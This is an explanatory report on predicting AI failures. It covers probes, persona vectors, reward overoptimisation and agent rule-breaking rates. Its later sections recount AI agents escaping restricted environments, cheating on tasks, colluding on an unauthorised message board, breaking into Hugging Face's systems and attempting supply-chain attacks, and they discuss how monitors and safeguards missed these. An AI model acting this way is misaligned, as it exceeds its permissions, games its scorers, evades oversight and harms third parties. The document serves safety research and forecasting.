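*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's weights carry out a task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used it to prove minimum levels of accuracy for one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a verifier program takes the weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance.

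Running the model on every list would also be a proof, but the computation required grows exponentially with K. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and about 10^18 lists of ten. An explanation of how the model works can reduce the computation. Suppose the attention operation gives most weight to the largest number and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. A proof could then check how much more weight attention gives to the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, and use the results to bound the accuracy on all lists.

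No explanation accounts for every weight exactly, and the leftover errors add up. Suppose that 100 small effects each change the score of the right answer by up to 0.01 in either direction. A worst-case proof must allow for a total error of 1. If the effects are random and independent, the total will usually be about 0.1. A model whose right answer leads by 0.5 would then almost always be correct, but a worst-case proof couldn't show it. The 2024 paper calls such "structureless errors" a key obstacle and suggests replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case. ARC's methods are designed for such estimates and handle randomness well, but they handle structure badly.

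### Forecasting what training data will do

A cruder description of a model's internals may be enough to predict some changes in its behaviour. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, looks for directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The researchers have a model answer the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic and with instructions not to be. The trait's persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

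To forecast the effect of further training, they measure how far the activations for the training answers lie along this vector, then subtract the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8). An average activation of (5, 10) for the training answers gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and an average of (5, 5) for the model's own answers gives 7. The difference of 4 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. The retailer could run this check before training a model on its staff's old chats, in case the staff tended to agree with whatever customers claimed.

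The researchers trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on datasets that included deliberately bad answers and mistakes in medicine or mathematics. The shift in activations along a persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the trained model showed the trait. But researchers can measure this shift only after training, so these correlations don't show how good the forecast is. The forecast comes from comparing answers before training, and it also correlated strongly with the later change.

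The vectors are only partly specific to their traits. The shift along one trait's vector correlated with the strength of a different trait (0.34 to 0.86), perhaps because bad data tends to worsen several traits at once. The method also requires someone to name the trait first, so it can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour no one has thought of.

### Warning before a failure starts

Activations can also show that a response is about to go wrong while the model is still writing it. A common tool is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation in one layer by a learned number, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. If the score passes a threshold, software can stop the response. This prevents harm only if it happens early enough, for example before a customer reads the model's promise of 900 pounds.

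Researchers usually judge how well a probe separates failed responses from healthy ones by its AUROC. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows that this measure can hide whether a probe gives any warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues studied responses that fall into a loop and repeat until they reach the length limit, and marked the first token of each loop as the onset.

The PREWARN protocol first sets the alarm threshold on one set of responses, so that at most a chosen share of healthy responses, here 5 per cent, raise an alarm. It then runs the probe on new responses with the same threshold and compares the first alarm with the onset. The table gives results for three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The adapted probe reads a slightly retrained copy of the model's layers, which requires a second forward pass. The plain probes read the model's own activations.

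| Model and monitor | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Apertus, plain probe | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus, adapted probe | 0.999 | 70% | 214 tokens before |
| Llama, plain probe | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral, plain probe | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

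The length rule flags a response only at its last token, after the response has hit the length limit. It therefore can never prevent a loop, even though it separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. AUROC doesn't capture this difference in timing between the rule and the probes, because each response is scored by its highest value at any token. A probe that responds only deep inside a loop can have as high an AUROC as one that responds before the loop starts.

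In the last 256 tokens before the loop began, the adapted Apertus probe flagged 52 per cent of tokens and the plain one 19 per cent. But the adapted probe had also flagged 35 per cent of earlier tokens. It may have detected early signs that the response would fail, or it may flag a lot of text for other reasons. Both probes raised their first alarm before the loop about equally often, so the extra flags added little if the first alarm stops the response.

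De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC, but the ranking agreed only weakly with how much of the stretch before a loop each probe flagged in new responses. The probes may also be partly detecting length, because loops on Apertus and Llama usually start after a healthy response would have ended. Random alarms would have come before the loop began 25 per cent of the time on Apertus, 34 per cent on Llama and 17 per cent on Mistral. The Mistral probe did better than chance, but it is more useful for detecting loops than for preventing them.

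A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is tolerable only for common failures. About 3 per cent of the Apertus responses looped, so a detector with that rate would raise roughly five false alarms for every three loops. If the retailer's model made 10 forbidden refunds in 100,000 replies, the same detector would wrongly stop about 5,000 replies, or 500 for each forbidden refund.

### Signs in the token probabilities

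Outsiders usually can't read activations, but some companies reveal the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to predict wrong answers to questions in mathematics, science and programming. They measured how uncertain the model was at each token, for example by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. They then tested whether uncertainty in the first few hundred tokens of the reasoning predicted a wrong answer better than uncertainty across all of it.

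They distinguish two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, so later tokens add mostly noise to a prediction of failure. With persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and the whole text is the best predictor. Anyone who treats agreement between repeated answers as confidence is most likely to miss committed failures.

The researchers report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they classified 14 combinations as committed on the basis that an early part of the text seemed to predict failure better than the whole, and then counted that same advantage as a successful prediction. The average advantage was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. When three models each answered a set of science questions 15 times, the uncertainty signals scored about 0.42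 and agreement between answers about 0.78. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, but each gain could have arisen by chance.

### Testing the monitor before release

Probes and uncertainty signals act during a response, so they don't show before release how often the model will fail. A developer who uses them to monitor the model now has to forecast how many failures the monitor will stop in time and how many good replies it will interrupt, on conversations unlike those used to build it.

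De Negri and colleagues tested this with prompts from sources they had kept out of training. The plain Llama probe still raised an alarm on almost every loop, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell from 59 to 20 per cent. On Mistral it fell from 26 to 12 per cent. A refund monitor could lose as much. If the retailer's model would otherwise make 40 forbidden refunds in 100,000 replies, a fall from 59 to 20 per cent in the share stopped in time would raise the number that get through from about 16 to 32. The retailer would therefore need to test the monitor on recent chats not used to build it, and again after each model update, since new weights produce different activations.

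## Predicting when agents will break their rules

A monitor that reads one response judges a single text, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which can change the situation it faces next. Suppose the retailer has its model work through a backlog of disputed refunds overnight, looking up orders, writing emails, running small programs and updating records. By the fiftieth step, the model's earlier changes may have created a situation that no tester set up.

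Steps that each look harmless can also add up to a violation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that got round an approval check this way. A grader can spot a promise of 900 pounds in a single reply, but to judge an agent it has to work out what a whole sequence of actions will lead to.

### A small risk over many steps

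Suppose that an agent has the same chance p of breaking a rule at every step, whatever happened before. Over n steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is 1 per cent over 10 steps and 26 per cent over 300. A developer who tested only ten-step tasks would see a violation rate 26 times lower than that of the retailer's overnight job. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over 300 steps, p would have to be below about 1 in 30,000.

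Steps in real tasks aren't independent, because some tasks are much more likely than others to lead to violations. Suppose that 2 per cent of the retailer's disputes can't be settled within the rules, perhaps because the order record is missing. In those disputes the model breaks a rule at 2 per cent of steps, and in all others it never does. The average risk is then 0.04 per cent per step, so the formula predicts violations in 11 per cent of 300-step tasks. The true share is 2 per cent, because violations occur only in the disputes that can't be settled within the rules, and nearly all of those have one. A tester who tried only the other disputes would see no violations.

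The risk that an agent breaks a rule can also grow during a task, because after each failed attempt the methods left to try are more unusual. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 per step for the first 50 steps and doubles every 50 steps. A developer who tested only the first 50 steps and assumed the risk stayed constant would predict violations in 0.3 per cent of 300-step tasks, but the true figure would be about 3 per cent.

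OpenAI saw signs of such growth in its long-running model. Earlier models had stopped at an obstacle and gone back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post results only to an internal chat, while the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. After an hour the model found a way out of its restricted environment and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on publishing. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training to improve this kept the model within its rules for longer. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught these failures.

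### When a higher score means worse work

Some rule-breaking starts in training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even when the score doesn't reflect what the developer wanted. Overoptimisation occurs when pushing the score higher makes the real result worse. Researchers have a quantitative law for it, but they derived it from single answers, not agents.

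In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a second, "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained the first reward model, the proxy, on the gold-standard model's labels. This let them compare the proxy score throughout training with the gold-standard score, which they treated as the true one.

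They measured how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new model is to give an answer than the old one was. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward after reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. A developer can also optimise without further training by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward then follows

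R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Both curves rise to a peak, then fall. The table gives values of the reinforcement learning formula for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

The true reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5 here. At e times that distance, about 12.2, the true reward has fallen back to its starting value, although the proxy score may have risen throughout. A developer who knows α and β can therefore forecast when to stop training.

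Gao and colleagues report that the formulas made accurate predictions in their experiments. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same distance from their starting point. A common precaution is to penalise a model for moving away from that point. In the reinforcement learning runs, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the true reward.

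The shape of the curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. The study approximated the "true" reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. Developers therefore can't use the formulas to calculate how much extra data would delay the peak.

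The law can serve as a warning about an agent, but it doesn't predict how often the agent will break its rules. Fitting the law's constants requires measurements of true quality, so the retailer's supplier would have to audit closed tickets by hand at several points in training. Even a well-fitted curve describes only average quality, so it can't distinguish an agent that has begun writing careless replies from one that has begun opening forbidden databases.

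OpenAI's training records are consistent with the general direction of the formula's predictions. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a review of the chains of thought from training runs behind an internal research model. Cheating became more common as training went on, and so did probing of computer systems outside the task. Training rewarded some of this behaviour, as when an agent asked to recreate a software library without seeing it gained access to the original and copied it. The published curves plot these behaviours against training time, not against distance and true reward, so they don't test the formula.

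### Tasks with no honest solution

An agent may cheat rarely in tests because honest methods usually work. Testers can instead set tasks that honest methods can't pass. They might ask a coding agent for a function that rounds prices up, then supply an automatic check that passes only if the function rounds down. An agent that follows the request fails the check, so a pass shows that it ignored the request or tampered with the check, and the pass rate measures how often it cheats. The instructions must state that the request takes priority over the check, or an agent could pass in good faith by treating the check as a correction.

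Hard tasks can also tempt an agent to break rules, even when they weren't designed to. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined this in its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026. According to a machine-generated summary on URIBurner, at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The rate among all runs, including failures, could be quite different.

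ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, accidentally became a large test of when agents break their rules. Each task asks an agent to attack a program through one specified software flaw. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these may be impossible, because not every flaw allows an attack. In July 2026, agents taking this test set up an unauthorised message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

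Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the result depended on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose that in 100 runs on eight-hour tasks an agent succeeds honestly 45 times, cheats 15 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 45 per cent if it counts as failure, and 53 per cent if the cheated runs are left out. The first rate implies a time horizon longer than eight hours, and the second a shorter one. A forecaster who extrapolates from earlier models therefore has to know how cheating was scored for each of them.

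There is little evidence on whether these tests predict how agents behave in deployment. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI built tests from the incidents and reports that improving results on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. It gives no rates, and it added new monitoring at about the same time, so the tests alone may not explain the improvement.

Test conditions can affect how often an agent breaks rules more than the choice of model does. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and software from its commercial products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. If an agent broke rules in 20 per cent of test runs without these additions, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2 per cent in the product. A developer who assumed the test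 rate applied to customers would greatly overestimate how often the product breaks rules. Relying on the product's safeguards, however, would leave the developer knowing little about what happens when someone runs the model without them.

### What came before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full cyber ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

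Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The table lists the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in a shared software store, then reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both in late May |
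| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

By 5 July, agents had already used the store to communicate and to leave their restricted environment, so the simplest baseline, that they would try again, would have been a useful forecast. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't know about the message board or see its significance. Better statistics would not have solved that problem, because the company already had the relevant observations.

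The scale was much harder to foresee. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her own account for Planned Obsolescence "The Hugging Face attack surprised me".

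Testing agents in isolation can't reveal how rule-breaking spreads between them. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would escape its restrictions on its own. Among 20,000 isolated agents, the expected number of escapes is two, and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. If the first agent to escape can publish its method where the others will read it, hundreds more may escape. The risk then depends on how many agents run at once and what they share, which a per-agent escape rate doesn't include.

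METR also found behaviour that went beyond ordinary reward hacking, with some agents running experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. A forecaster who assumed each agent would pursue only its own score would not have expected this. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, in which working with other agents had been useful.

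The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified flaw, but OpenAI had not built that check. If METR is right, a forecaster could not have predicted the attack from the scoring program alone, and would also have had to anticipate the agents' mistaken belief about it.

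METR's findings also have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

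Agents from other companies have behaved in similar ways. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among them, and AISI found agents acting outside their assigned tasks when it ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing happened.

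### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, after the attack. It concluded from its alignment tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in a new simulated test, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

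| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target, OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed tasks, OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Completed an unrequested attack, AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The figures in the first row come from OpenAI's launch announcement, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a security company, objects that the announcement left out less favourable findings by outside testers. The Next Web reported the percentages and conditions of AISI's test. AISI used a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop dangerous cyber work. The test was a simulation in which the targets lay outside the agent's task and nobody had asked for an attack.

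These results can all be correct, because they measure different things. AISI's percentages include only completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's tendency to attack and its ability to succeed. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 32 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in one attempt out of five and Astra in nine out of ten. Sol would then complete an attack in about 6 per cent of runs and Astra in about 29 per cent. Astra would be more dangerous but no more inclined to break rules. Separate figures for attempts and successes would show whether the models differ in their tendency to attack, their ability to succeed, or both.

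OpenAI's result of zero violations also needs careful interpretation. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a violation rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. On 9 September, six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also clarified how its honeypot, a test that offers the model a tempting chance to break a rule, related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. If a developer has trained a model on similar temptations, a good result is better evidence of how the model handles those temptations than of how it would handle new ones.

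These figures show that a forecaster can't assume two models will rank the same way in one test as in another, but none of them comes from customers' use of Astra. The retailer would learn more by testing both models with its own tools, instructions and filters, and by including some disputes that have no permitted solution.

### A forecast that prevents its own test

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Those tests supported a forecast that agents running on the model would exceed their permissions when customers used them, but without a release, the forecast can't be checked against customer use.

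Holding back a model that fails a test may well be the right decision, but it can't count as a successful prediction. Suppose a developer tests ten models, releases the six that pass and holds back the other four. If one of the six later breaks its rules, the test was right about five of the six models it passed. Nobody learns how many of the other four would have behaved well, so a test that failed models for irrelevant reasons could have the same record. A stricter developer also releases fewer models, which leaves it fewer outcomes to check the test against.

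Limited use under close monitoring can supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI gave its long-running model to a small number of staff, withdrew it after the failures and later restored it with new safeguards. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then saw no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use. These results don't test the original forecast, which concerned the model without the new safeguards. Replays can also make a safeguard look better than it is, because an agent doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour.

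### Making the case before training

The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so evidence gathered only for a release decision would have come too late. Developers could instead be required to justify a training run before it starts. Safety-critical industries use a document called a safety case for similar decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

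In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It planned to gather this evidence from smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI also kept many other jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements. For models with Astra's cyber abilities, it now aims to guard against unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by attackers, both during development and before deployment.

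A safety case for training has to describe a model that doesn't exist yet, and small runs may make that model look safer than it will be. In one of the training runs that OpenAI reviewed after the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious forms rose sharply. A developer who extrapolated the overall rate from the early part of that run would have forecast no change.

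A developer can make its safety case less dependent on such forecasts by arguing that an agent could do no harm even if it tried. The developer then has to predict weaknesses in its own software instead of the model's tendencies. That is also difficult. OpenAI meant its test environment to keep agents off the internet, but they got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Since the attack, OpenAI has planned several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough for an agent to get out, and fixed thresholds for intervening in a training run. In June, an alert reached the staff on duty, but they let the test continue. A useful safety case would therefore have to specify in advance which observations require stopping a run and who has the authority to stop it.
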